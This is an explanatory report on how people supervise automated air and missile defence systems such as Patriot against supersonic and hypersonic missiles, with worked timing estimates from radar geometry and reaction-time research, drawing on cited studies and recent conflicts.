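# Human limits in supervising automated air and missile defence against supersonic and hypersonic threats

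## What does the person watching an automated air defence system do?

An air and missile defence system finds attacking aircraft and missiles and destroys them before they reach the city, base or ship it protects. It links radars and other sensors to computers and to launchers, which hold guided missiles called interceptors. Engineers have automated much of this work since the 1970s because fast missiles leave crews too little time to do it by hand. People at the console still watch what the system finds and proposes, and they approve, correct or stop it.

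Most of the examples below come from Patriot, the US Army's truck-borne system, which entered service in 1984, and from the combat information centre of a warship, where the crew runs the sensors and weapons. For both crews, attacks are rare and sudden. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls a general asking in 2004 how a crew could be vigilant at the proper time, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision.

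### The threats

Mach 1 is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second at sea level. A subsonic cruise missile, such as the American Tomahawk, stays below that speed and flies much like a small pilotless jet. Supersonic missiles fly between Mach 1 and Mach 5. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) described supersonic missiles then in development that would skim the sea and manoeuvre hard near the ship.

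A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor early and then coasts along an arc that a computer can predict. Some long-range ones re-enter the atmosphere at close to Mach 25, according to *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017), a US Army study of Patriot crews. *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat* (Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson, 2025) explains that NATO reserves the word "hypersonic" for weapons that can sustain flight above Mach 5 inside the atmosphere and manoeuvre there, so speed alone does not qualify a weapon. There are two main kinds. A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle up, typically to between 20 and 60 kilometres, and releases it; the vehicle then glides without power, turning on the way, and dives on its target. An air-breathing engine powers a hypersonic cruise missile throughout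 its flight, and the missile can stay low.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that a glide vehicle travels no faster than a ballistic warhead. It is difficult to defend against because its path, and so its target, is hard to predict. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson write that Russia's Kinzhal, often listed as a hypersonic weapon, is technically a ballistic missile with very limited ability to manoeuvre. Successes against it therefore reveal little about defence against other kinds of hypersonic weapon.

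### One engagement, from detection to result

The radar sends out pulses, and a computer separates the echoes of flying objects from those of hills, waves and rain. When successive echoes fit the path of one object, the computer opens a track, which is a symbol on the screen with a position, height, speed and heading. From then on the crew works with the track and usually cannot see the object itself. If the computer has built the track wrongly, the crew has to discover this from other information.

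Identification means working out what an object is and whose it is. The computer classifies the object by comparing its speed, height and path with those of known types of aircraft and missile. The main tool for establishing whose it is, identification friend or foe (IFF), sends a coded radio query to an aircraft and treats a correct coded reply as proof that it is friendly. Crews know that a missing reply proves much less, because a friendly aircraft with a broken or wrongly set transponder does not answer and an airliner has no military code to give. In a desktop exercise that Graves and colleagues gave to 20 Patriot soldiers, three unknown aircraft failed to answer. Eighteen soldiers asked battalion headquarters to verify the tracks, eighteen chose to wait and watch, and only one marked the aircraft as hostile.

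Graves and colleagues explain that Army units engage ballistic missiles and air-to-surface missiles once they are classified as such, without establishing whether they are friendly or hostile. A friendly aircraft that the computer has misclassified as a missile can therefore lose the protection of an identity check.

Next the computer ranks the threats, chiefly by what each could hit and how soon, and assigns each target a launcher and a number of interceptors. The interceptor then launches and flies towards the point where it is predicted to meet the target. Patriot's PAC-3 missile switches on its seeker as it nears the target, and the crew can abort the shot until impact. Finally, a person or the system must check whether the target survived, because it may need another interceptor. The US Navy's specification for its combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides the work into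 similar stages, from "detection and entry" to "engagement assessment".

In a Patriot battery, the radar and its computer do most of the work. A soldier quoted in an article by AFCENT, the US Air Force's command in the Middle East, says the radar handles detection, identification, classification, tracking and missile guidance. Three people sit in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter that is the battery's only crewed equipment during operations. The tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or warrant officer, protects friendly aircraft in the sector, talks to headquarters and decides whether to fire. The tactical control assistant, normally a sergeant, launches the missile on the officer's authority, as the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019) also describes. The third soldier runs communications. Graves and colleagues found more junior soldiers in the crews than the manuals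 suggest. Specialists served as assistants, and in one unit a private routinely did.

On a warship, more people share the job. According to the Navy's *Division Officer Training*, separate operators detect and track air and surface contacts, and an identification operator works beside them. Their supervisor is responsible for the accuracy of the contact information and reports to the officer who coordinates the ship's weapons. An operator's error can therefore reach that officer as an established fact.

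### Modes, loops and rules set in advance

How much the crew does depends on the mode. In manual mode, a person chooses the target and the weapon and gives the command for each step of the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement, but a person must authorise it before the system fires. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. A Patriot crew can also limit automatic engagement to selected types of target and decide on the others itself.

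In semi-automatic operation, the system fires only after a person approves, so the human is "in the loop". A person supervising automatic operation is "on the loop" and has a limited number of seconds to veto an engagement. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use "on the loop" more narrowly, for a user who controls only the planning of what the automation will do. Their distinction between "management by consent" and "management by exception" is closer to the difference between approving and vetoing.

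The Army did not at first intend Patriot to fight in automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where few friendly aircraft could stray into the line of fire. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. Hawley's early studies found its engagement logic too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the first guidance was to leave the mode off. But engaging ballistic missiles was too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army gained great confidence in it.

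Automatic fire still follows human instructions, but people give them earlier. Commanders enter the conditions under which the system may engage by itself, for example that a track is fast, low and inbound and gives no IFF reply. Navies call these pre-set rules doctrine. Ousborne argued in 1993 that ships' crews should manage their weapons through such rules instead of reacting to each threat in real time. Commanders then judge a whole class of tracks, hours or weeks before any of them exists. During the attack, the operator at the console has the narrower task of judging whether a particular track really belongs to the class the commanders had in mind.

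### Watching the sky and watching the machine

The operator has to notice both when something dangerous appears and when the machine has gone wrong. The machine may have missed an object, misclassified one, or be running in a mode that the crew has forgotten. The operator can notice a danger by responding to what the screen shows, but noticing a machine error requires a reason to doubt the screen, such as a flight plan, a radio call, or the knowledge that a real ballistic missile does not fly along a friendly air corridor.

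Both tasks depend on situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. For an air defence crew, what is around includes the system itself. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and had them rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. With 8 as the worst, an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, an inability to put critical information together averaged 5.6, and accepting the machine's recommendations without thought averaged 3.0. These rankings are opinions, and the researchers noticed that warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on Patriot, worried more about uncritical acceptance than others did.

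Crews spend much of the working day on routine tasks such as initialising equipment, entering new airspace orders, reporting faults and making sure launchers are reloaded. Even in the Army's certification exercises, which pack three or four simulated air battles into a day, Graves and colleagues saw only one or two situations a day that required a decision beyond prioritising tasks. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of five air defence failures, argues that automation has paradoxically both minimised the operator's role and made it impossibly complex.

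### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can fail through a missed attack or a wrongful engagement. A missed attack is a real threat that is engaged too late or not at all. A wrongful engagement is a shot at a friendly, neutral or civilian aircraft, or at nothing. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of Patriot's eleven engagements destroyed allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles.

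Precautions against firing on harmless aircraft tend to increase the risk of failing to fire on attackers, and vice versa. Suppose a crew combines everything it knows about a track into a single score for apparent hostility and fires whenever the score passes a threshold. Attackers score higher on average than harmless aircraft, but the two groups overlap because a lost airliner, for example, can look like a bomber. In this example, harmless tracks average 0 and attackers average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

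| Threshold for firing | Attackers missed | Harmless tracks fired on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever the groups overlap. Moving the threshold, which psychologists call the response criterion, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the crew needs better evidence that reduces the overlap. Collecting it takes time, and if the crew waits too long, the attack gets through. Harmless tracks also far outnumber attackers on most days, so even a 2% rate of wrongful fire would be intolerable, because the crew would fire on about 20 of every thousand harmless aircraft.

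Armies set the criterion for firing by order. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly; under "weapons tight", only at what it has identified as hostile; under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a formal order. After the second shooting in 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, required its own authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. The rule guarded well against another wrongful engagement, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission, and in Hawley's words the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came for Patriot to engage, so it never became clear how many the rule would have let through.

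The mode also determines what happens when an operator is inattentive or undecided. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire and the attack gets through, whereas in automatic mode it fires whether or not it should.

### What researchers have to go on

Evidence about how well people do this work comes from several sources, each with a weakness. Laboratory tasks, in which volunteers watch a screen for rare signals, allow many tightly controlled trials, but nobody's life depends on the answer. Simulators resemble the real console more closely and can use trained crews, but participants know that an attack will come within the hour, which a crew on an ordinary watch does not know. Field studies such as the Patriot interviews record real working conditions but rely heavily on what soldiers say about themselves. Accident inquiries examine real decisions made in real danger, but the cases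 are few and the investigators already know how each one ended. Hawley accuses the Army's board of hindsight for concluding that an officer had enough evidence to stop the shot at the F/A-18.

Secrecy limits the evidence further, and almost nothing is public about how crews handle hypersonic weapons. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson cite Ukraine's claim in August 2024 to have intercepted 30 of 117 hypersonic missiles, but they advise caution because the true rates, the area defended and the supply of interceptors are unknown. Even an exact figure would describe the whole defence, from radar to warhead, and would not show when an operator noticed the track, what the screen displayed, or whether a person or a pre-set rule released the interceptor. The two officers, one of them a former commander of a Dutch Patriot unit, write that operators have "mere seconds" to verify, identify, prioritise, decide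 and engage. This is an informed professional judgement, but no published measurements of crews at work yet support it.

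## How many seconds does a fast missile leave?

Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson judge from experience that the operator has "mere seconds", and simple geometry is enough to check this. A missile's speed determines how long it takes to arrive. The defenders can use only the time left after their radar detects it, and the curve of the Earth shortens that time when the missile flies low.

### The radar horizon

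Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a distant target that flies low lies hidden behind the bulge of the Earth. It comes into view at the radar horizon, which is approximately:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

Both heights are in metres. The factor would be about 3.57 if the waves travelled in straight lines, but the atmosphere bends them slightly downwards, so the radar reaches a little further. Because the formula uses the square roots of the heights, each extra metre of mast adds less range than the one before.

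For a ship's antenna 20 m above the water and a missile flying 5 m above the waves, the radar horizon is about 28 km away. A subsonic missile at Mach 0.9 covers that distance in roughly 90 seconds, a Mach 3 missile in 27 and a Mach 5 missile in 16. Sea-skimming flight at Mach 5 is a research aim, and no fielded weapon is known to achieve it. Drag and heating at that speed are severe at sea level, where air is densest.

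These times optimistically assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. A low target's echo can be very weak. For a missile 12 feet above the sea and 10 nautical miles (19 km) away, Ousborne calculated that the choice of radar frequency alone could change signal strength by 16 to 27 decibels, a factor of about 40 to 500. A missile can therefore be above the horizon for some seconds before the crew has a track.

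### From warning to a time budget

The crew cannot use all of the 27 seconds, because the interceptor needs time to fly out and has to destroy the missile far enough away that the wreckage does not hit the ship. The crew's time budget runs from first detection to the last moment when launching an interceptor is still useful.

The following example assumes that the interceptor must meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship, that it averages 900 m/s on the way, and that the system takes 8 seconds to react. The first two values are round figures chosen for illustration. The third comes from the National Research Council's *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998), in which a committee modelled a hypothetical air defence system that needed 8 seconds to form a firm track, identify the target and launch.

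An interceptor flying at 900 m/s takes 5.6 seconds to cover 5 km. The Mach 3 missile covers 5.7 km in the same time, so the interceptor must launch when the missile is still 10.7 km away. The missile takes 16.6 seconds to fly from the horizon to that point. The system uses 8 of those seconds, which leaves 8.6 for any human check.

| Missile at 5 m | Horizon to impact | Time budget | Left for a human check |
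|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.9 | 90 s | 68 s | 60 s |
| Mach 3 | 27 s | 16.6 s | 8.6 s |
| Mach 5 | 16 s | 7.8 s | none |

Increasing a missile's speed from Mach 0.9 to Mach 3 reduces the warning time to a little under a third, but it reduces the operator's time to a seventh, because the system's reaction and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. The Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) puts the time available to a ship's defences against a hypersonic cruise missile at one-fifth of what a traditional missile allows. If the system's reaction and the interceptor's flight take the same time in both cases, the operator's time must fall to less than one-fifth.

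The 8.6 seconds depends heavily on the assumptions. If the system reacts in 4 seconds, the person has 12.6 seconds, and raising the antenna to 30 m adds another 4. But if the captain wants the missile destroyed at 10 km instead of 5, the person has no time left. In the example, the person also waits until the system has finished. A crew that starts checking while the computer is still working has more time, and since the committee's 8 seconds include identification, they may already cover some of the human work. The example includes no time for a second attempt, and if the interceptor misses at 5 km, the missile is 4.9 seconds from the ship.

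Published estimates for real missiles are somewhat longer. *Sunburns, Yakhonts, Alfas and the Region* (Kopp, 2000) gives a warship 37 to 46 seconds against a Russian missile that flies its final run at Mach 2.9, and 50 to 60 seconds against two slower supersonic types. It assumes that the ship first detects them 20 to 25 nautical miles (37 to 46 km) away. Under the horizon formula, an antenna would have to be about 46 m high to detect a missile flying at 5 m from even the nearer distance. Detection at Kopp's range would roughly double the time left for the human in the example, to about 18 seconds. With either figure, the person has more time than it takes to press a button in response to a signal, but must use that time to read and judge a track.

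### Why height matters as much as speed

A missile at an altitude of 28 km, well within the band where glide vehicles fly, clears the horizon of the same 20 m antenna about 700 km away. Mach 8 in the cold air at that height is about 2.4 km per second, so the missile is then nearly five minutes from the ship. If the radar can detect it at that range, the crew has about eleven times as much warning as with the Mach 3 sea-skimmer, even though this missile flies more than twice as fast.

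A radar's detection range depends on its power and on the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the target reflects radar signals. The National Research Council's committee assumed a hypothetical radar that could detect a target with a cross-section of one square metre at 160 nautical miles (296 km). Range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so the same radar would detect a target with a hundredth of that cross-section only at about 94 km. Range also varies with the fourth root of the radar's power, so doubling it through power alone takes sixteen times as much power.

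In the National Research Council committee's model, a Mach 8 missile flies at 115,000 feet (35 km), and an interceptor averaging Mach 5 needs about 23 seconds to climb that high. If the system takes the same 8 seconds and the interceptor must reach the missile before it passes overhead, a person has about 90 seconds to check a missile with the larger radar cross-section and about 5 seconds for one with the smaller. The committee concluded that cross-section affected a hypersonic missile's survival more than any other factor, including whether it flew at Mach 6.5 or Mach 8. The model dates from 1998 and describes no real system, and the committee expected better radars and faster interceptors to follow, but a smaller cross-section still shortens the range at which a given radar can detect a missile.

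### Manoeuvre, uncertain targets and salvos

If a missile turns after the interceptor's launch, the predicted meeting point moves, and the interceptor may lack the speed or agility to reach it. A crew can wait for a better prediction before launching, but that leaves less time to respond. The 3M-54 Alfa, the Mach 2.9 missile in Kopp's article, can cut that time abruptly. It cruises at subsonic speed, finds the ship with its own radar, then sheds its cruise airframe and sprints the rest of the way at about 15 feet above the sea, in a zigzag according to its maker. If it sheds the airframe in view of the ship, a crew that was planning on a minute has only seconds.

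Another problem is that a crew may see a high, manoeuvring weapon long before they know whom it threatens. A glide vehicle 700 km away could be heading for any of several cities or bases, and it can delay the turn that reveals its target. Some of the nearly five minutes will therefore pass before a battery's crew know that the missile is theirs to deal with. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson list what an operator must then determine: whether the likely target is on the list of assets to defend, whether the warhead might be nuclear, whether the battery has suitable interceptors left, and how many to fire.

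Attackers can also send several missiles at once. Kopp considered a ship whose interceptors need a radar beam to illuminate the target during the last seconds of their flight. He allowed 5 seconds of illumination for each missile and 2 seconds to swing the beam to the next one. The ship destroys the first missile at 10 to 12 nautical miles, and each later one 2.8 to 3.8 nautical miles closer in. It destroys the third at 3.5 to 5 nautical miles, about where interceptors become ineffective, so it has only its decoys and close-in gun against the fourth. These figures apply to older ships with a single illuminator. Ousborne was already describing a radar that would switch its beam rapidly among several targets, and interceptors with their own radar seekers do not need the beam.

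Operators also have difficulty handling several missiles at once, and better radars do not remove it. If four Mach 3 missiles clear the horizon together and one operator checks them in turn, the 8.6 seconds allow about two for each. The Associated Press reported in *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) that Russia's raids on Ukraine combine ballistic missiles with cruise missiles, drones and decoys. The defenders must therefore track many objects at once and decide which to target with scarce interceptors.

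### The dispute over long-range weapons

Against weapons that cross continents, the concern is how many minutes governments, as well as crews, have to respond. A 2017 study by Richard Speier and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND, put the warning time for a hypersonic attack at about six minutes. RAND's announcement of the study, *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles*, explained that such missiles manoeuvre and fly very fast, which leaves less time to respond. Speier feared that their spread would give nations "an incentive to become trigger-happy".

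Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, challenged the idea that glide vehicles shorten the warning at all. They modelled a one-tonne glider based on the HTV-2, an American test vehicle, and compared it with two ballistic warheads launched by the same type of rocket. One warhead followed the usual high arc, which rises more than 1,000 km above the Earth, and the other a flatter, shorter path called a depressed trajectory. The glider begins its glide at about 6 km per second, but the air that holds it up also slows it down, and after 6,000 km of gliding it has lost half its speed. In the model it arrives later than the warhead on the depressed trajectory and only modestly sooner than the one on the high arc.

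The same air heats the glider until it glows. Tracy and Wright calculated surface temperatures well above 1,000 kelvin and compared the resulting infrared light with what American warning satellites can detect. The Defense Support Program satellites, which date from the 1970s, would detect the launch and the first 19 minutes of the glide, about three quarters of its maximum range. A sensor like those of the newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) would detect almost all of the glide. Once the glider becomes too dim for that sensor, it can still travel up to 400 km forward or 200 km to the side, so an area about the size of Pennsylvania remains under threat. They concluded that gliders are unlikely to reduce response time meaningfully.

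Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which sensor gives the warning. At two points on the modelled glide, the glider is travelling at 3.5 km per second at a height of 37 km, and at 1.6 km per second at 26 km. By the horizon formula, a ground radar can first detect it about four minutes away in the faster case and seven in the slower. RAND's six minutes falls between them, so it is a reasonable figure for a country that depends on ground radar. Most countries have no warning satellites of their own, but the United States and Russia do, and would know of the launch much earlier.

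Both sides have an interest in the answer. Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for arms control. Its *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021), written for general readers, says that the speed of these weapons is nothing new. *Complex Air Defense*, by Karako and Dahlgren, says that hypersonic weapons leave "little time to react" and calls for new interceptors and sensors. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which make such equipment, supported that report. Tracy and Wright's modelling is open to inspection, and its account of the flight agrees well with earlier estimates. Its treatment of the satellites is weaker because the real sensitivity of SBIRS is secret, so they used a figure from a 2004 study of a hypothetical system of the same kind.

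Even if they are right about detection, a battery that receives a satellite warning still has to find the glider with its own radar before it can guide an interceptor. The warning lets a government know that an attack is under way and can alert crews a quarter of an hour in advance, but the last few hundred kilometres matter most for the crew at the target. *Defending Against Hypersonic Weapon Threats* (Lingel, 2025), a later RAND paper, still lists short flight time and the strain on command and control among the dangers.

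### What the wars in Ukraine and Iran add

The Associated Press reports that Ukraine's defences have minutes, and sometimes only seconds, to detect and intercept a ballistic missile. According to the Ukrainian air force, Patriot is the only system in the country that can stop Russia's main ballistic missile, the Iskander-M. Interception rates have varied too widely for time alone to explain them. In June 2026 Ukraine intercepted every missile in one raid on Kyiv, including the fast Zircons, according to *NATO dotrzymało słowa, Ukraina strąciła wszystkie superpociski Rosji*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek Interia. In September President Zelensky claimed that Ukraine had intercepted 60% of the ballistic missiles in another attack on the city, as reported in Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026). Yet the rate for September to November was about 8%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's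 *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), based on 26 interceptions and an outside group's estimate of 331 launches.

Flight times cannot have shortened enough between June and November to account for this, but the supply of interceptors did change. The New Voice of Ukraine cites reports that Washington was holding back about 60 Patriot missiles and that some launchers stood empty. Russia may also have altered how its missiles fly. Because an empty launcher fails however early the warning comes, the bad months provide little evidence of whether there is enough time to intercept. The good nights are more informative, since they indicate that a loaded battery in the right place can complete an engagement in the time available.

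It is also doubtful that any of these weapons tested the defences as a true hypersonic missile would. The Kinzhal is essentially a ballistic missile. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson treated the Zircon as a true hypersonic cruise missile and pointed to its lower interception rate, but Ukraine's military intelligence agency disagreed in August 2026. Rushton (2026) reported in *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals capabilities of Russian Zircon missiles* that the agency recorded a top speed of Mach 6.8, not the Mach 9 Russia had claimed, and described a solid-fuelled missile on a quasi-ballistic path. Ukraine has an interest in belittling a Russian weapon, but it can also observe the missiles directly because they come down on its territory. If the agency is right, the war has produced no clear case of a defence facing a missile that cruises low under power above Mach 5.

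The fighting with Iran leaves a similar gap. On 1 March 2026, Mishra (2026), in *Fattah-2 Hypersonic Missile Used for the First Time Against US Forces*, reported the first combat use of a weapon that Iran calls hypersonic, citing an Iranian military source. The Stimson Center's *Iran's Claims of Developing a Hypersonic Missile Raise Doubts* had already questioned whether the original Fattah, announced with a top speed of Mach 15, was what Iran claimed. Interceptions of Iran's ordinary ballistic missiles are better documented. Kasapoglu's *Between Attrition and Adaptation* reports that Iran fired more than 570 in the twelve-day war of June 2025, that the defenders intercepted 270, and that fewer than 50 hit bases, populated areas or critical infrastructure. On 7 June 2026, Israel's military said it had intercepted all 11 missiles that Iran fired that day, according to Space War's *Israel army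 says Iran committed 'grave mistake' by firing missiles*.

These missiles had to travel more than a thousand kilometres on high arcs, and several countries had sensors and interceptors in place. The results show what a defence can do when it has minutes of warning and the missiles follow a predictable path. Iran is trying to make that path less predictable. Fabian Hinz, an independent missile expert quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said that Iran has seen which manoeuvres work best against missile defences, and that every use in combat yields more data.

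### What newer satellites could change

The older American warning satellites scan the Earth once every 10 seconds, and a Mach 8 missile moves 24 km between scans. Tracy and Wright's SBIRS-like sensor scans every second and locates a missile to within 300 m, which would be accurate enough to direct a ship's radar search. Karako and Dahlgren, like Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson, want a layer of space sensors that can track a manoeuvring weapon continuously, and the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, depends on the same idea.

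If a satellite's warning allowed the ship to finish its 8 seconds of preparation before the Mach 3 missile cleared the horizon, the operator's time for a check would almost double, from 8.6 to 16.6 seconds. It is uncertain whether satellites could give such early warning of a sea-skimmer. Satellites lose sight of the modelled glider below 1.6 km per second, and a Mach 3 missile at sea level flies at about 1.0 km per second, although the heat of its engine would make it easier to detect. Ousborne proposed an infrared sensor on the ship's mast, which in some conditions would recognise a small supersonic missile at nearly twice the range of the search radars of 1993. Such a sensor measures an object's heat and position, but these do not establish whose it is.

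## How quickly can a person take in a new threat and act?

Whether 8.6 seconds is enough for a human check depends on what the check involves. A person can press a button within half a second of a light coming on, but judging a track takes much longer because the operator has to find and read the evidence before choosing what to do.

### From noticing to acting

To respond to a new threat, an operator must notice that something has changed, look at the right part of the screen, read what is there, compare it with what else they know, choose a response and act. Nobody appears to have published timings of all these stages at an air defence console, but other experiments give a rough idea of how long each takes.

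*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers of an automated car received a warning to take back control. On average, they looked up from what they were doing after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked their mirrors after about 3 seconds.

People reading a display typically rest their eyes on each point for about 0.2 seconds. An operator who checks a track's height, speed, heading, IFF reply and distance from an air corridor therefore needs at least a second, even if one glance at each is enough. Experts can take in a lot at a glance, but they miss things. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%.

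Holding facts in mind for comparison slows a person only slightly. *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures* brings together experiments in which each extra item in memory added about 46 milliseconds to a quick response, so five extra items would add about a quarter of a second.

### Why choosing takes so little of the time

Simple reaction time is the time a person needs to give one known response to one known signal. Choice reaction time is longer, because several signals are possible and each requires its own response. The Hick–Hyman law describes how much longer:

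RT = a + b × log2(n + 1)

Here RT is the reaction time and n is the number of equally likely options. The constant a is the time taken to see the signal and move the hand, and b is the time that each doubling of n + 1 adds. *Information Theory and Cognition* explains that Hick added the 1 because he treated "no signal" as one more possibility.

With a = 0.2 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds, a response takes 0.35 seconds with one option, 0.5 with three and 0.65 with seven. Going from one option to seven adds only 0.3 seconds, and an operator deciding about a track rarely has more than a few, such as firing, holding fire or asking headquarters.

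These constants are, if anything, slow. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* describes a pilot test in which six young adults pressed whichever button had a light beside it. They needed about 0.3 seconds, plus 0.031 seconds for each doubling of the number of buttons. When they had to press the button opposite the light, each doubling added 0.068 seconds, so an awkward console layout makes choosing slower.

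Researchers disagree about whether practice stops people from responding more slowly when they have more options. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many options they had. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* cites others in which the number of options still had a sizeable effect after 5,000 and even 15,000 trials. For an air defence crew, the difference in response time would be tenths of a second.

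### Timing a whole decision to fire

The closest published timing of a complete decision to fire comes from fighter aircrew. In *Optimisation cognitive de la prise de décision dans les systèmes fortement automatisés*, Hurault, Froger and colleagues (2025) tested 70 members of French fighter squadrons on a laptop. Each trial began with a five-second text briefing that gave the target type, a landmark, the target's position relative to it and the attack heading. A ten-second video then showed the view from an aircraft diving on a target. The aircrew had to press one key to fire if all four details matched the briefing, and another to hold fire if any did not.

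The 39 experts, who averaged nearly 1,200 hours in fighters, took 6.6 seconds and were right 73% of the time. The 31 less experienced aircrew took 7.1 seconds and were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. After 45 minutes of practice with feedback, the less experienced group took 6.4 seconds and was right 61% of the time.

Choosing between two keys takes about 0.44 seconds under the Hick–Hyman law, with the constants used above. The experts therefore spent roughly six of their 6.6 seconds finding the target, working out directions and checking the four details. A better trigger or a simpler menu could save very little time, but a display that made the comparison easier might save seconds.

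Some of the work would go faster for an air defence operator, who does not have to find a building from a moving aircraft and can read a track's speed and heading on the console. But Hurault and colleagues' aircrew knew that a decision was coming within ten seconds and exactly which four details it would depend on. The length of the video may also have influenced the times, since people who have ten seconds tend to take longer than people who have five.

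Some decisions about a machine's advice are quicker. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of drivers' decisions about an automated car's suggestions, drivers needed no more than 3.5 seconds on average to respond to a suggestion with a key press. This resembles approving an engagement that the computer has prepared, although the drivers could judge the suggestion against the traffic in front of them.

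Simulations of other defensive tasks provide less evidence about how fast people decide. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten people without military experience protected a simulated site against intruders and other threats. An assistant based on a large language model suggested the next step, but it did not shorten their response times, and they found it distracting when many threats came at once. Each suggestion also took up to about ten seconds to generate. A newer model might be faster, but people would still have to read its advice.

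*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulated a swarm of drones and ground vehicles that needed a supervisor's authorisation before acting on a threat. The mission went ahead in every run when authorisation came within 10 seconds of the threat being confirmed, and in none when it took 20 seconds. No person took part, so the results do not measure how quickly people respond. The software discarded evidence after a set time, which limited how long a supervisor could think. The paper recommends basing this limit on how long people are likely to need.

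### Two threats at once

When two signals come close together, people respond to the second more slowly than if it had come alone. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* describes the standard experiment, in which each signal requires its own response and the experimenter varies the gap between them. As the gap shrinks, the second response slows, but the speed of the first usually doesn't change.

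*The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* sets out the usual explanation, that people can perceive one signal while responding to another but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose a person takes 0.1 seconds to perceive an alarm, 0.3 to choose a response and 0.1 to carry it out. If a second alarm sounds 0.1 seconds after the first, the person has perceived it by 0.2 seconds but can't start choosing a response to it until 0.4, when the first choice is finished. The second response is then complete 0.7 seconds after its alarm instead of 0.5.

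Some researchers think this limit is built into the brain, and others think people adopt it as a strategy, according to *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts*. If it is a strategy, training might shorten the delay. But *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer* found that practice at one kind of multitasking did not help with others, so a crew would probably have to practise handling salvos specifically.

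The refractory delay is only a few tenths of a second and would hardly matter by itself against a salvo. The operator loses more time by having to read the tracks one after another. If each decision took 6.6 seconds, as it did for the expert aircrew, the operator would finish the second decision after about 13 seconds. In a salvo of four Mach 3 missiles, the operator could fully check only the first within 8.6 seconds.

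A crew can avoid a queue of tracks by dividing them among several people or by judging the whole raid at once. A single judgement is much faster, but it means nobody separately checks a friendly aircraft that the computer has wrongly included in the raid.

### Taking over from a machine

Research on automated cars offers far more data on how quickly people respond when they must take over from a machine. Take-over time is the time from a warning, or from a dangerous event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average take-over time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual groups ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds.

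Much of this variation came from how much time the drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Across the studies, drivers took 2.3 seconds on average in urgent situations and 4.0 when there was little urgency. Drivers holding a device, such as a phone, took 1.3 seconds longer than those who were not. Drivers were also one second faster at their second take-over in an experiment than at their first, which matters for crews who may never have faced a real attack.

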